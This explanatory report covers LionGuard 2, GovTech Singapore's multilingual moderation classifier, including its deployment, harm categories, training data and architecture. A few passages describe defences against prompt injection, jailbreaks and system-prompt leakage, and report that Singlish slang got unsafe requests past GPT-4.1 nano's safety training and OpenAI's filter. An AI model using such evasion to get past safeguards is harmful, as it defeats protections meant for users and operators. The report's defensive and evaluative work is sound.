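# LionGuard 2: GovTech Singapore's Multilingual Content Moderation Model

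## What is LionGuard 2, and how does the Singapore government use it?

LionGuard 2 is a small program that reads a text and scores how likely it is to be harmful. Engineers call this a moderation classifier, or a guardrail when it is used with a chatbot. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, released it in July 2025 with a technical report co-written by its staff and researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. LionGuard 2 gives every text an overall safe-or-unsafe score, plus scores for six kinds of harm (hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct). It handles English, Chinese, Malay and, less reliably, Tamil. It also handles Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, which mixes in words and grammar from Chinese languages, Malay and Tamil.

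Singlish is a major reason for the project. Singaporeans often mix several languages within one sentence or conversation, which is called code-mixing. For example, "best makan spots in Singapore, leh" is English except for "makan", the Malay word for eating, and the Singlish particle "leh". Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) argue in *LionGuard 2* that moderation systems have added more and more languages but still work poorly on such local mixtures.

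The query "where to find sexy chio bu?" comes from a prompt the developers wrote to generate Singaporean-sounding training texts. "Chio bu" is Hokkien slang for an attractive woman. A filter whose training data never included the phrase would have to rely on the word "sexy", which also appears in plenty of harmless writing, so it could easily let the query pass. This example is only an illustration, but Tan and colleagues do demonstrate that local acronyms and slang got unsafe requests past both the safety training of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI language model, and OpenAI's separate moderation filter. LionGuard 2 flagged the same requests. The developers picked those inputs themselves, so the demonstration shows that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

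### Precision, recall and F1

Recall is the share of harmful texts that a moderation classifier flags, so it is lower when the classifier misses more of them. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, so it is lower when more of the flagged texts are harmless.

Suppose 100 harmful texts arrive, mixed in with safe ones. The filter catches 80 of them and also flags 20 safe texts by mistake. Recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The filter raised 100 flags in total and 80 were right, so precision is 80% too. F1 combines the two numbers as their harmonic mean:

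F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean here is 80, on a scale from 0 to 100. It stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a filter can't get a good score by flagging everything. If 100 of 1,000 texts were harmful and a filter flagged all 1,000, its recall would be 100% and its precision 10%, for an F1 of about 18.

### One message through a government chatbot

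Say a resident types a question into an agency's chatbot. Before the language model receives the question, the application passes it to LionGuard 2, which acts as an input filter. An embedding model converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and LionGuard 2 converts those numbers into scores between 0 and 1. If a score is above a threshold, the application can block the question. Otherwise the language model writes an answer, and LionGuard 2 scores it as an output filter before the resident sees it.

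The second check is useful because an innocent-looking question can still produce a harmful answer. It may also catch some of what the input filter misses, because a slang request may well produce an answer in standard English, which is easier to classify.

Nearly all of the time LionGuard 2 takes to check a text is spent on the embedding step. On a single ordinary processor, Tan and colleagues report speeds of about 250 tokens (word fragments) a second for the embedding and 15,000 for the classifier. They report about 300 for the whole process, but that can't be right if the embedding step runs at only 250. Their figures for the separate steps imply an overall speed slightly under 250, so checking a 100-token question would take about 0.4 seconds. Processing texts in batches or storing embeddings for reuse would reduce the delay.

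Teams can also use LionGuard 2 outside live traffic to test a chatbot by running its answers through the classifier and counting how many are labelled unsafe.

### AI Guardian: Litmus and Sentinel

Inside the government, LionGuard 2 runs on AI Guardian, GovTech's suite of AI safety products for public agencies. The suite has two parts: Litmus, which tests an application before launch with inputs meant to provoke unsafe behaviour, and Sentinel, which supplies guardrails once the application is in operation. According to GovTech's *Governing AI Responsibly* (2026), agencies use the results from Litmus to work out which guardrails they need.

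According to *Responsible AI* (2025), an article by the United Nations Development Programme, Litmus tests both the underlying language model and the application an agency has built on it, because some risks appear only in the conversations of a particular service. The article also describes Sentinel as able to flag, block or modify a harmful response before it reaches the user.

LionGuard is one guardrail among several in Sentinel. In an undated page of its guidance for public officers, GovTech lists these:

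- LionGuard, for harmful language in the Singapore context, in both inputs and outputs.
- PromptGuard, for prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to override a chatbot's instructions or its safety training.
- Off-Topic, for questions outside the application's purpose.
- Cloak, for personal data such as names and addresses. GovTech described its direct integration with Sentinel as still to come.
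- System-Prompt-Leakage, for answers that reveal the developer's standing instructions to the model. GovTech marked this one as "coming soon".

LionGuard 2 offers no specific protection against a politely worded jailbreak or an answer that reveals someone's home address. An agency would need other filters for these.

Agencies can access LionGuard in a few ways. Developers can call Sentinel directly over its programming interface (API). GovTech also runs a service that provides language models over an API, and Tan and colleagues write that developers using it can apply LionGuard in the same Chat Completions request that calls the model. The most recent route is PlatformAI, GovTech's platform where agencies build, test and deploy AI applications. Thian reports in *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* that GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, presented PlatformAI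 in an April 2026 speech. It gives agencies access to approved commercial language models with Sentinel guardrails built in. This probably does more for coverage than the other routes, because teams get some filtering without having to ask for it. Thian does not say whether LionGuard is among the guardrails that PlatformAI turns on by default.

### What the Responsible AI Playbook advises

GovTech's Responsible AI Playbook provides guidance for public officers. Its chapter on filters, *Overview of Guardrails*, notes that most leading language models already have safety training, and recommends adding a separate moderation layer. It adds that generic moderation models may not fit a local context well enough, and gives LionGuard as its example of a model built for Singapore.

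Some of GovTech's advice aims to reduce the need for filters. It suggests using structured inputs instead of free-form text where possible, and checking that inputs are of the expected kind. For example, a language model can check that text pasted into a résumé field is a résumé. GovTech acknowledges that a jailbreak detector trained on known attacks may miss new ones, but still recommends having one for the common cases.

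The Playbook also warns that using an external service means sending data to a third party, and tells officers to check their organisation's rules first. This warning also applies to anyone who runs the standard version of LionGuard 2 on their own, because they have to send every text they screen to OpenAI to obtain embeddings. A later "lite" variant works with an embedding model that users can run themselves. The Playbook's table of harm categories still lists the seven from the first LionGuard, so it is not a reliable guide to LionGuard 2's categories.

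GovTech's explainer *What is Responsible AI?* (November 2025) lists the steps in order: start with the Playbook, test with Litmus before launch, and apply Sentinel before going live. Tan and colleagues say LionGuard 2 is not foolproof and recommend human oversight alongside it in high-stakes settings. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, said in October 2026 that AI companies' existing safeguards, including content filters, are insufficient, partly because malicious users can turn to openly available models instead (CNA, *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*, 2026).

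### Is Sentinel a trial or a working service?

GovTech has described Sentinel's maturity differently at different times. GovTech's *Sentinel* (2025), the product page on the government's developer portal, carries a last-updated date of 22 May 2025 and the label "proof of concept", which was still there in November 2026. The Playbook's list of guardrails, which seems to date from 2025, lists Sentinel as in "closed beta" and open only to public officers and government applications. On 4 August 2025, UNDP wrote that agencies were piloting both Litmus and Sentinel across a range of uses.

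Later descriptions have no such labels. By November 2025 GovTech was telling agencies to apply Sentinel before launch, and in April 2026 it presented Sentinel as both a standard part of AI Guardian and a built-in feature of PlatformAI. GovTech's *AI Applications in Government* (2024) provides the strongest evidence of regular use, reporting that about one-third of all government agencies use Litmus and Sentinel daily. The article is dated January 2024 but discusses LionGuard 2, so GovTech must have revised it after July 2025. These statements indicate that Sentinel was in daily use by 2026 and that the "proof of concept" label is most likely out of date.

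The timing weakens the claim in Tan and colleagues' abstract that deployment within the government demonstrates "practical efficacy at scale". Their report first appeared in July 2025, when the platform was in a pilot phase according to UNDP, and it gives no usage figures. LionGuard 2 was in use, but nothing published at the time allows an outsider to judge how widely it was used or how well it worked in practice.

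GovTech plans a similar filter for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human input). GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents*, from June 2026, reports that the agency will automatically check for offensive language entering or leaving its AI systems. LionGuard does this in Sentinel, but the description does not establish that LionGuard will be the filter.

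### What GovTech released, and on what terms

GovTech's *LionGuard 2* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face brings together the technical report, the model weights (the learned numbers that make the classifier work), two later variants, a set of training texts and a public demo. Access differs from item to item:

| Item | Who can get it | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Anyone | Research and public-interest purposes only, according to the report |
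| Synthetic training texts (about 2,100) | Anyone | Public download |
| Full training set (26,207 texts) | GovTech | Private, for reasons of user privacy and copyright |
| Hosted API | Government applications | Internal use only |
| Web demo | Anyone | GovTech logs anonymised inputs to improve its models |

A language model produced the public training texts by rewriting Singaporean forum comments as chatbot queries. If these are the 2,098 synthetic texts in the full training set, as their matching number suggests, they make up 8% of it. The authentic local comments, which make up over three-quarters of the set, remain private. Outsiders can therefore run and test the classifier but cannot rebuild it from the same data.

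Anyone can download LionGuard 2's weights and host the classifier themselves, but the API is not open to the public. Tan and colleagues say API access is limited to internal government applications. GovTech's demo page, *LionGuard*, lists self-hosting separately from Sentinel, a managed service for public-sector agencies. The phrase "open-source API" has caused some confusion about this. Thian's *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs* calls LionGuard 2 an open-source API service for any text-based language-model system, and GovTech uses nearly the same words in its own article on AI applications.

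It is unclear whether even the weights of LionGuard 2 can be called "open-source", because that depends on the licence. GovTech released the first LionGuard under the MIT License, which allows commercial use and resale, with added clauses that apply Singapore law and send disputes to arbitration there. The text of the LionGuard 2 model card covers the harm categories and includes sample code but does not specify a licence. The first version's licence may not carry over, because a limit to research and public-interest use would conflict with plain MIT terms. A company that wants to use LionGuard 2 in a product would be safer checking the terms with GovTech first.

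Public uptake appears small. The Hugging Face collection showed about 100 recent downloads for LionGuard 2 and fewer for each variant. Government use goes through the hosted service, so these counts mostly exclude it.

### What is not public about the deployment

The one-third figure is the only public number on adoption. It covers Litmus and Sentinel together, so an agency that uses Sentinel only to block prompt injection could be counted. GovTech has not published how many agencies use LionGuard 2 or named the chatbots that use it. Its article on AI applications features the OneService chatbot, which handles over 30,000 municipal cases a month, and Pair, the assistant on all government-issued devices, but does not connect either to LionGuard.

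GovTech also does not disclose how much traffic LionGuard gets. Its *Annual Report 2024/2025* (2025) devotes a page to LionGuard, Litmus, Sentinel and the Playbook but gives no usage figures for them, although it reports daily volumes for a healthcare-claims platform a few pages earlier. Tan and colleagues write that GovTech monitors usage patterns on AI Guardian to spot abuse, so it presumably has some usage data.

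The thresholds agencies use are also unknown. The published tests flag a text when its score passes 0.5, but Sentinel lets agencies adjust this threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but raises more false alarms, so an agency that has changed the threshold will see different error rates from the published ones.

Even if the threshold were known, precision and F1 would still depend on how much of the traffic is harmful. The filter in the earlier example caught 80 of 100 harmful texts and wrongly flagged 20 safe ones. If the test included 1,000 safe texts, it misjudged 2% of them. At the same error rates, a chatbot that received 10,000 safe messages for every 100 harmful ones would still have 80 harmful messages caught, but false alarms would rise to 200, precision would drop to 29% and F1 to 42. Most people who write to a government chatbot presumably have an ordinary question,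 so the share of flags that are wrong could be much higher in service than on a test set rich in harmful texts. GovTech has released no error rates from live use that would show whether it is.

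## What does LionGuard 2 count as harmful?

LionGuard 2 sorts harmful text into six categories, four of which have two levels of severity. GovTech staff drew up the categories for testing the government's chatbots. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) set them out in *Measuring What Matters*, and Tan and colleagues adopted them for the classifier. The examples below come from these two papers and the LionGuard 2 model card.

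| Category | Level | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate | 1: Discriminatory | Derogatory remarks or negative stereotypes about a protected group | "Women should just marry rich and stay home" |
| Hate | 2: Hate speech | Calls for harm or violence against a protected group, or attempts to justify it | "Burn down their temple" |
| Insults | None | Mockery or humiliation that doesn't involve a protected trait | "You're as useless as a broken MRT [metro] door" |
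| Sexual content | 1: Unsuitable for minors | Mild or factual discussion of sex | "We had a one-night stand last weekend" |
| Sexual content | 2: Unsuitable for all ages | Explicit or graphic material | "Give me a list of top 10 sex positions" |
| Physical violence | None | Threats, descriptions or glorification of harm to living beings | "If I see him at Clarke Quay, I'm going to whack him" |
| Self-harm | 1: Ideation | Suicidal thoughts, or encouragement of self-harm | "I feel like ending it all" |
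| Self-harm | 2: Action or suicide | Self-harm that is under way or imminent | "I'm on the rooftop at Toa Payoh, ready to jump" |
| All other misconduct | 1: Not socially accepted | Unethical behaviour that may be legal | "Let's spread fake rumours about her" |
| All other misconduct | 2: Illegal | Crimes under Singapore law, including requests for help with them | "Anyone know where to buy illegal knives in Geylang?" |

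A text can fall into several categories or none. Each row of the table has its own score, so a developer gets ten category scores as well as the overall safe-or-unsafe score. Within a category, any text that counts as Level 2 also counts as Level 1, so hate speech also counts as discriminatory.

The levels let operators match their response to the severity of the content. Goh and colleagues suggest that an operator might warn a user for discriminatory language and immediately ban a user for hate speech. They advise against splitting categories further unless the operator would respond differently to each part.

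### How the categories changed from the first LionGuard

The first LionGuard had seven categories and no severity levels. In the paper on that version, GovTech staff describe combining the categories of OpenAI, Meta and Google's Jigsaw unit with two Singaporean codes of practice for internet content. Nobody has published an official conversion between the two versions, but the definitions correspond roughly like this:

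| First LionGuard | Nearest match in LionGuard 2 | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful | Hate | The list of protected traits no longer names sexual orientation, nationality or caste |
| Harassment | Insults, or physical violence if there is a threat | No separate category for harassment |
| Toxic | Insults, hate, or misconduct Level 1 | Rude language now depends on its target |
| Encouraging public harm | All other misconduct | Now also covers legal but unethical behaviour |
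| Encouraging self-harm | Self-harm | Names suicidal thoughts explicitly, no longer names eating disorders |
| Sexual | Sexual content | Sex education now counts, at Level 1 |
| Violent | Physical violence | Now explicitly covers threats and glorification |

Removing the "toxic" category was probably the most useful change. In the first version's dataset, 7,295 texts had that label and no other category had more than 695. Because the label covered most of the unsafe texts, an operator could learn little from it except that a text was unsafe.

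### Protected traits, and why abuse about sexuality counts as an insult

An attack on a person or group is hate if it concerns a protected trait and an insult if it doesn't. Tan and colleagues' instructions for labelling the training texts list eight protected traits. Race, religion, descent and place of birth come from Article 12 of Singapore's Constitution. Age, gender, marital status and family responsibilities, and disability come from the Tripartite Guidelines on Fair Employment Practices. The instructions treat this list as complete and classify derogatory language about sexuality as an insult because sexuality is not on it.

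For example, "women are too emotional to lead" would be discriminatory hate, while the same sentence about gay men would be an insult. Insults have no severity levels, so a call to attack gay people would be classed as an insult and physical violence, not hate speech. Under the first LionGuard's definitions, all three examples counted as hate.

There is a reasonable case for following national law. Goh and colleagues recommend that definitions of hate match the characteristics protected by national anti-discrimination law, because this makes the categories easier to apply in regulated sectors. With a published legal list, civil servants also don't have to decide for themselves which groups deserve protection. This matters more where the public disagrees, and *The Promise and Pitfalls of the Workplace Fairness Act 2025* (Tanne, 2026) describes sexual orientation as a contentious issue in Singapore.

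The objection is that abuse of gay people ranks lower than the same abuse of a religious group, although it may do just as much harm. An agency that blocked hate but allowed insults would let through abuse of gay people that it would block if it targeted a religious group. The overall safe-or-unsafe score should reduce this problem, because it counts insults as unsafe too, but it doesn't help an agency that acts on individual categories.

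The legal basis is also weaker than the labelling instructions suggest. Tanne points out that the Constitution does not apply between individuals, and the Guidelines are about employment, so neither determines what a chatbot filter should classify as hate. TAFEP, which handles workplace discrimination complaints, says on its page *Being Fair* that the traits named in the Guidelines are common examples and the list is "not exhaustive". The manpower minister, Tan See Leng, said during the debate on the new law that the Guidelines still protect sexual orientation and gender identity, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Current scope of workplace fairness law is just a beginning*. GovTech could therefore have classed abuse about sexuality as hate and still followed one of its two chosen sources.

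The instructions leave unclear which category covers abuse of transgender people. The protected traits include gender but not sexuality, and the instructions don't mention gender identity. The accompanying glossary defines a rude Singlish term for a transgender woman but doesn't assign it to a category.

### How the Workplace Fairness Act compares

Parliament passed the Workplace Fairness Act, Singapore's first law against workplace discrimination, in January 2025. Tanne expected it to take effect in 2026 or 2027. The official text, the Government Gazette's *Workplace Fairness Act 2025* (2025), lists 11 protected characteristics: race, religion, nationality, language ability, marital status, pregnancy, caring for relatives, age, sex, disability and mental health condition.

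The Act's list includes nationality, language ability and mental health condition, which LionGuard 2's list omits, but it lacks LionGuard 2's descent and place of birth. If GovTech adopted the Act's list, mocking someone's depression or poor English could be classified as hate instead of insults.

Abuse about sexuality would stay where it is, because the Act specifies that "sex" does not include sexual orientation or gender identity. AWARE (2025), a Singaporean women's rights group, objected that LGBTQ people were the only group whose characteristics the Act explicitly excluded. In Singapore Law Watch's *Govt committed to building fair and harmonious workplaces*, the government responded to such criticism by saying that no workplace discrimination is acceptable, but that the law is "tightly scoped for now" to avoid disrupting workplace norms too suddenly.

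GovTech already uses the Act's list in its testing, where Goh and colleagues cite it as the basis for their hateful test prompts. An attack on someone's nationality could therefore count as hate when GovTech tests a chatbot, but as an insult under the labelling rules for the filter that protects the same chatbot.

### Four borderline texts

The labelling rules are clear about some texts that a reader might classify differently. The classifier was trained on labels made under these rules, but its predictions may not always follow them.

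"Let's talk about how condoms work" counts as Level 1 sexual content. The rules put factual sex education at this level because it may be a concern for readers under 16. Level 2 requires explicit or graphic detail.

Strong vulgarities that describe a situation or mood without attacking anyone, such as swearing about a long queue, generally count as Level 1 misconduct. Level 1 also includes "Let's bully her online until she leaves school", another of the developers' examples. The misconduct category is designed as a catch-all, so if a text seems inappropriate but doesn't clearly match the other five categories, labellers choose the closer of the two misconduct levels.

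The threat "I'm going to smash that vending machine tonight" counts as Level 2 misconduct (illegal activity). It doesn't count as physical violence because that category covers only harm to living beings. If the speaker also threatened the machine's owner, the text would count as physical violence too.

A message that uses a slur for Indians and threatens to break an Indian neighbour's jaw is both hate speech and physical violence. The slur alone would be discriminatory, and the threat raises the message to Level 2. Labellers have to check for violence separately because hate speech doesn't always threaten bodily harm. For instance, "Burn down their mosque" is hate speech, but its only explicit target is a building.

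### Why an agency might ignore some of the scores

Suppose a health agency runs a chatbot that answers questions about contraception and sexually transmitted infections. Many ordinary questions from users would meet the definition of Level 1 sexual content. If the agency blocked everything with a high score at that level, it would block questions the chatbot is meant to answer. It could ignore that score and still block explicit material at Level 2. It would also need to be careful with the overall score, which may well flag the same harmless questions.

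Self-harm calls for a different response. Someone who tells a health chatbot about suicidal thoughts should probably get a supportive reply and a helpline number rather than an error message, and a high Level 2 self-harm score could trigger an alert to staff. Goh and colleagues give the contrasting example of a shop's refund chatbot, whose owner may want it to avoid the subject because of liability.

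Other services would choose differently. A homework helper for children might block both levels of sexual content. A chatbot that takes crime reports would have to accept descriptions of assaults, which the labelling rules count as physical violence even if the writer is the victim. A municipal complaints service could reasonably ignore misconduct Level 1 so that residents can swear about a blocked drain, but it would then miss some plans to bully or humiliate people. A separate category for swearing that isn't aimed at anyone would avoid this trade-off.

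### What the categories leave out

LionGuard 2 covers only "undesirable content", one of three branches in Goh and colleagues' original list. The other two are specialised advice (legal, financial and medical) and political content (domestic politics, geopolitics, and policies on race and religion). GovTech considers both risky for a government chatbot. People may trust bad advice because it seems to come from the state, and political remarks could undermine the public service's neutrality.

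These risks depend heavily on the application, which may be why the classifier omits them. A tax chatbot should not answer "Can I take Panadol and antihistamine together?", but a pharmacy service normally would. Goh and colleagues exempt a biology teaching chatbot from their medical-advice tests for the same reason.

The comparison tables in Tan and colleagues' report show further exclusions:

- personal data and intellectual property
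- fake news, conspiracy theories and false advertising
- election-related content and the promotion of political beliefs
- religious missionary content
- the promotion of extremist content, although terrorism counts as illegal misconduct
- unqualified medical, legal and financial advice

Texts on these subjects can still trigger a score for another reason. A false rumour about a classmate counts as misconduct because it harms her, and so does asking how to secretly record a private conversation. But a polite answer that gives the wrong eligibility rules for a housing grant fits none of the six categories. Government chatbots probably make this kind of error more often than they produce hate speech, and agencies need other checks to catch it.

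### How other vendors' categories map onto these six

To compare LionGuard 2 with other moderation systems, Tan and colleagues mapped each system's categories to LionGuard 2's. They left out predictions in categories with no LionGuard 2 equivalent, such as privacy.

Amazon's categories are the easiest to translate because hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct all have a direct match in LionGuard 2. Microsoft's "hate" category is translated as both hate and insults, so it is unclear which of the two its filter detected. OpenAI's separate category for sexual content involving minors is translated as general sexual content. An agency that switched from OpenAI's filter to LionGuard 2 would lose that specific warning.

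Tan and colleagues map the "defamation" category in Meta's Llama Guard models to insults, which is probably the worst match. Defamation is a false claim that damages someone's reputation, whereas most insults make no factual claim at all. Comparing someone to a broken train door, for example, is rude but not defamatory. On RabakBench, the developers' own Singaporean test set, Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of only 3 for insults, while the other systems scored between 30 and 56. That score is weak evidence of how well Llama Guard 4 handles the categories Meta designed it for.

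The developers also classify the same idea differently when converting categories from SORRY-Bench, a public test set. They count "libelous words" as misconduct Level 1, which better matches their own example about spreading fake rumours. They count another SORRY-Bench category, "social stereotype promotion", as an insult, although the labelling rules class negative stereotypes about protected groups as hate.

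These mismatches distort comparisons between individual categories but not the overall safe-or-unsafe results, because a text is unsafe under either label. Political text is an exception, because the same kind of text could be outside the taxonomy in one test and harmful in another. Tan and colleagues exclude "political belief promotion" when they translate SORRY-Bench, but they count "controversial topics, politics" as misconduct Level 1 in BeaverTails, another public test set.

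## How was it built, and what changed from the first version?

Both versions of LionGuard combine an existing embedding model with a small classifier trained on Singaporean texts. For LionGuard 2, the developers replaced the embedding model, the classifier and the models that labelled the training texts. They also used much less training data.

### The first LionGuard

GovTech started with about 8.9 million comments posted between 2020 and 2023 on three Singaporean subreddits and on Eat-Drink-Man-Woman, a HardwareZone forum notorious for toxic comments. Only a small minority of these comments were unsafe, partly because forum moderators often remove the worst. The developers therefore sampled 69,000 texts from threads that discussed controversial topics or contained offensive words. They added 69,000 texts from the remaining threads and used 70% of the combined 138,000 for training.

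The developers used large language models to label the data. They tested four on 200 difficult texts that they had labelled themselves, and dropped Meta's Llama 2 because it labelled nearly everything unsafe. The other three (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and PaLM 2) labelled the whole dataset. The developers trained the safe-or-unsafe classifier only on the 99,597 texts, out of 138,000, on which all three agreed.

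GovTech also paid 95 crowd workers to label 11,997 of the texts, with three workers on each. All three gave the same safe-or-unsafe answer only 52.9% of the time. When the workers and the models were each unanimous, their labels matched 94.1% of the time. That figure covers only 3,332 texts, presumably the clearest ones, so it is limited reassurance about the rest.

For the embedding, BGE Large, a general-purpose open model, beat two specialised ones. GovTech compared them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1. BGE Large scored 0.819, against 0.194 for SingBERT, which its developer had tuned on Singlish, and 0.083 for HateBERT, which was retrained on offensive Reddit comments. The choice of classifier mattered much less. Ridge regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, did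 slightly better than a neural network (0.819 against 0.792), so GovTech used a separate ridge classifier for each category. The whole *lionguard-v1* repository is about 100 kB.

The main weakness was a shortage of examples of the rarer harms. The full dataset had 82 texts labelled as self-harm and 101 as harassment.

### A smaller and more varied training set

Tan and colleagues trained LionGuard 2 on 26,207 texts from three kinds of source:

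- 20,333 comments from the Singaporean forums used for the first version.
- 2,098 comments that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote as chatbot queries.
- 3,776 texts from public English datasets: 2,558 from WildGuardTrain (a collection of safety prompts and responses), 924 from Reddit forums, including ones about suicide and depression, and 294 titles of videos on a pornography site.

The rewritten queries help because people write differently to a chatbot than on a forum. In one of the developers' examples, "your advice is garbage" becomes "how I scold my colleague for his trash advice?" This turns an insult into a request for help with one, so rewriting can change the type of harm. The labels can still be correct if the labelling models judge the rewritten text.

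Tan and colleagues say the training set is 70% smaller than the first version's. That is roughly right if the comparison is with the first version's training split of about 97,000 texts. But the first version's safe-or-unsafe classifier learned only from texts with unanimous labels, probably about 70,000, and the reduction from that number is closer to 60%.

Much of the reduction was deliberate. The developers removed near-duplicates, cut examples of the most common harms so that the six categories were more evenly represented, and discarded many safe texts because this improved recall. About 3,400 texts in the final set, or 13%, are unsafe, compared with about 6% in the first version's dataset. The developers also found that a mix of 85% local and 15% English texts worked best.

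The forum comments may be outdated. The report's description suggests that they all come from the first version's collection. If so, none is more recent than 2023, and slang that appeared later is missing. GovTech warned in its first paper that changes in Singlish could make the classifier less effective over time.

### Choosing the labellers with the Alt-Test

The developers again used language models as labellers, but chose them more formally. They compared six models with six human annotators using the Alternative Annotator Test, or Alt-Test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether a model can replace a human labeller. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe how it works:

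1. Leave out one human annotator.
2. For each text, check how well the model's label matches the remaining annotators' labels, and how well the omitted person's label matches them.
3. Count the share of texts on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a discount, ε, which reflects the extra cost of human labour.
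5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the model does at least as well as one annotator on 44 of 50 texts (88%), and the annotator does at least as well as the model on 42 (84%). This lead is far too small to be statistically significant on its own, but the model wins comfortably if the annotator's share is discounted by 20 percentage points. A pass therefore depends heavily on the discount, ε, and can mean that the model is nearly as good as a person and much cheaper.

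For ranking models, Calderon and colleagues recommend the average advantage probability, the model's share from step 3 averaged over all the annotators. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the paper on RabakBench, describes the comparison that LionGuard 2 relies on. The six trained annotators, all fluent in Singlish, labelled 50 texts. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini (low reasoning setting) and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked highest, ahead of Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3 and Amazon's Nova Lite. The paper's description of the method includes the ranking measure but not the discount or the pass mark.

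Chua and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Against the human consensus, Gemini scored 0.72, o3-mini 0.69 and Claude 0.68. These are good scores for a subjective task, but 50 texts is a small sample for six categories, four of which have two levels. Calderon and colleagues consider 50 to 100 texts enough. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a variant for cases where different people label different texts, found that about 100 are often enough.

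The three chosen models then labelled the training data, and the developers discarded every text on which the models disagreed. Tan and colleagues report that this worked better than majority voting, even when texts with split votes were given less weight. The drawback is that the training data contains fewer borderline cases.

Unanimous labels can still be wrong, especially if the models share a misleading instruction. Chua and colleagues write that human annotators recognise "jump down MRT track" as a common expression of frustration, and they criticise other moderation systems for flagging it as self-harm. Yet LionGuard 2's labelling prompt instructed the models to make a similar mistake by giving "Fail exams again confirm jump down MRT track" as an example of suicidal ideation.

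### Which data helped

Tan and colleagues trained the same classifier on different sets of data to see how much each contributed. The average F1 was 80.3 with local comments alone, 45.3 with public English datasets alone, and 81.5 with both. They conclude that the local data contributed most.

It probably was, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the data's origin from that of its quantity. The report does not give the sizes of these training sets. If they followed the proportions of the final mix, the local set was more than five times as large. The choice of English data also mattered. The developers tried and rejected three other public datasets (Aegis 2.0, Aya Red-teaming and HateXplain) and found that some of the data they excluded lowered F1 by as much as 30%.

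The experiments on Tamil gave a different picture. The developers used GPT-4o mini to translate the Singlish texts into Malay and Tamil, then measured F1 on the Tamil portions of RabakBench and two other Singaporean test sets:

| Training data | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | SGToxicGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singlish and English (final model) | 66.5 | 64.5 | 71.5 |
| Singlish only | 50.9 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
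| Singlish plus translated Malay and Tamil | 23.1 | 36.5 | 23.1 |
| Translated Tamil only | 21.2 | 21.3 | 9.2 |

Machine translation clearly hurt performance. After reading some of the translations, the developers suspected that GPT-4o mini had softened the toxic content or misunderstood the context. Better prompting might have helped, since Chua and colleagues used the same model to translate RabakBench and included up to 20 expert-checked translations as examples in the prompt.

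The first two rows are more surprising because adding English data raised Tamil scores by 16 to 42 points but the overall average by only 1.2. The two experiments may have used different test sets or versions of the data. Either way, the evidence that local data matters most is much weaker for Tamil than for Singlish.

The final training set contains no machine-translated text, and its only Chinese, Malay or Tamil comes from words mixed into Singlish. LionGuard 2 can still classify whole sentences in these languages because the embedding model was already trained on them and gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers. A classifier trained to recognise threats in English can therefore often recognise them in Malay.

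### From embedding to scores

This makes the choice of embedding model especially important. Tan and colleagues trained the same classifier on embeddings from six models, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large did best in all four RabakBench languages, although the published table appears to contain errors. They suggest it did better because it represents each text with 3,072 numbers, while most of the others use 1,024. They don't report testing this by shortening the OpenAI embeddings, which OpenAI's API allows.

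The embedding model is frozen, so training doesn't change it. In the released code, *lionguard2.py*, two shared layers reduce the 3,072 numbers to 256 and then to 128. Seven small "heads" then turn those 128 numbers into scores, with one head for each harm category and a binary head for the overall safe-or-unsafe score. The developers train all seven together with equal weight. The classifier has about 849,000 parameters and is 3.2 MB in size. Nearly 93% of the parameters are in the first layer, so extra heads add few parameters.

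The binary head is separate, so the overall score can disagree with the category scores. Across five test sets totaling 43,075 texts, the binary head flagged 4.2% of texts that no category head flagged, and missed 0.7% that at least one category head flagged. An agency that relies on the overall score will sometimes block a message with no category to explain why. Tan and colleagues kept the binary head because it improved F1.

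For categories with two severity levels, the head produces two probabilities:

(p₁, p₂) = σ(Dense₂(h)), where p₁ = P(y > 0), p₂ = P(y > 1) and 0 ≤ p₂ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1

Here h is the head's internal representation of the text, Dense₂ is a layer with two outputs, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The severity y is 0 for no harm, 1 for Level 1 and 2 for Level 2. So p₁ is the probability that the text is at least Level 1, and p₂ is the probability that it is Level 2.

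Suppose the hate head gives p₁ = 0.82 and p₂ = 0.31. At a threshold of 0.5, the text counts as discriminatory but not as hate speech. The scores also imply an 18% chance that the text is not hateful at all and a 51% chance that it is exactly Level 1.

Each of the two sigmoid outputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the Level 2 score, p₂, can be higher than the Level 1 score, p₁. When that happens, the released code replaces both with their average. This makes the scores consistent, but it can change the decision. For example, if the self-harm head gave 0.2 for Level 1 and 0.6 for Level 2, both would become 0.4, and an alert set at 0.5 would not go off. The developers could have avoided the problem by having the second output estimate the chance of Level 2 given Level 1, and multiplying it by p₁. They don't report how often the code averages the scores.

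The main differences between the two versions are:

| | First LionGuard | LionGuard 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training texts | About 97,000 before dropping disagreements | 26,207 |
| Sources | Forum comments | Forum comments, rewritten queries, English datasets |
| Labelling models | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2, PaLM 2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Embedding model | BGE Large (open) | text-embedding-3-large (OpenAI only) |
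| Classifier | Separate ridge classifiers | One neural network with seven heads |
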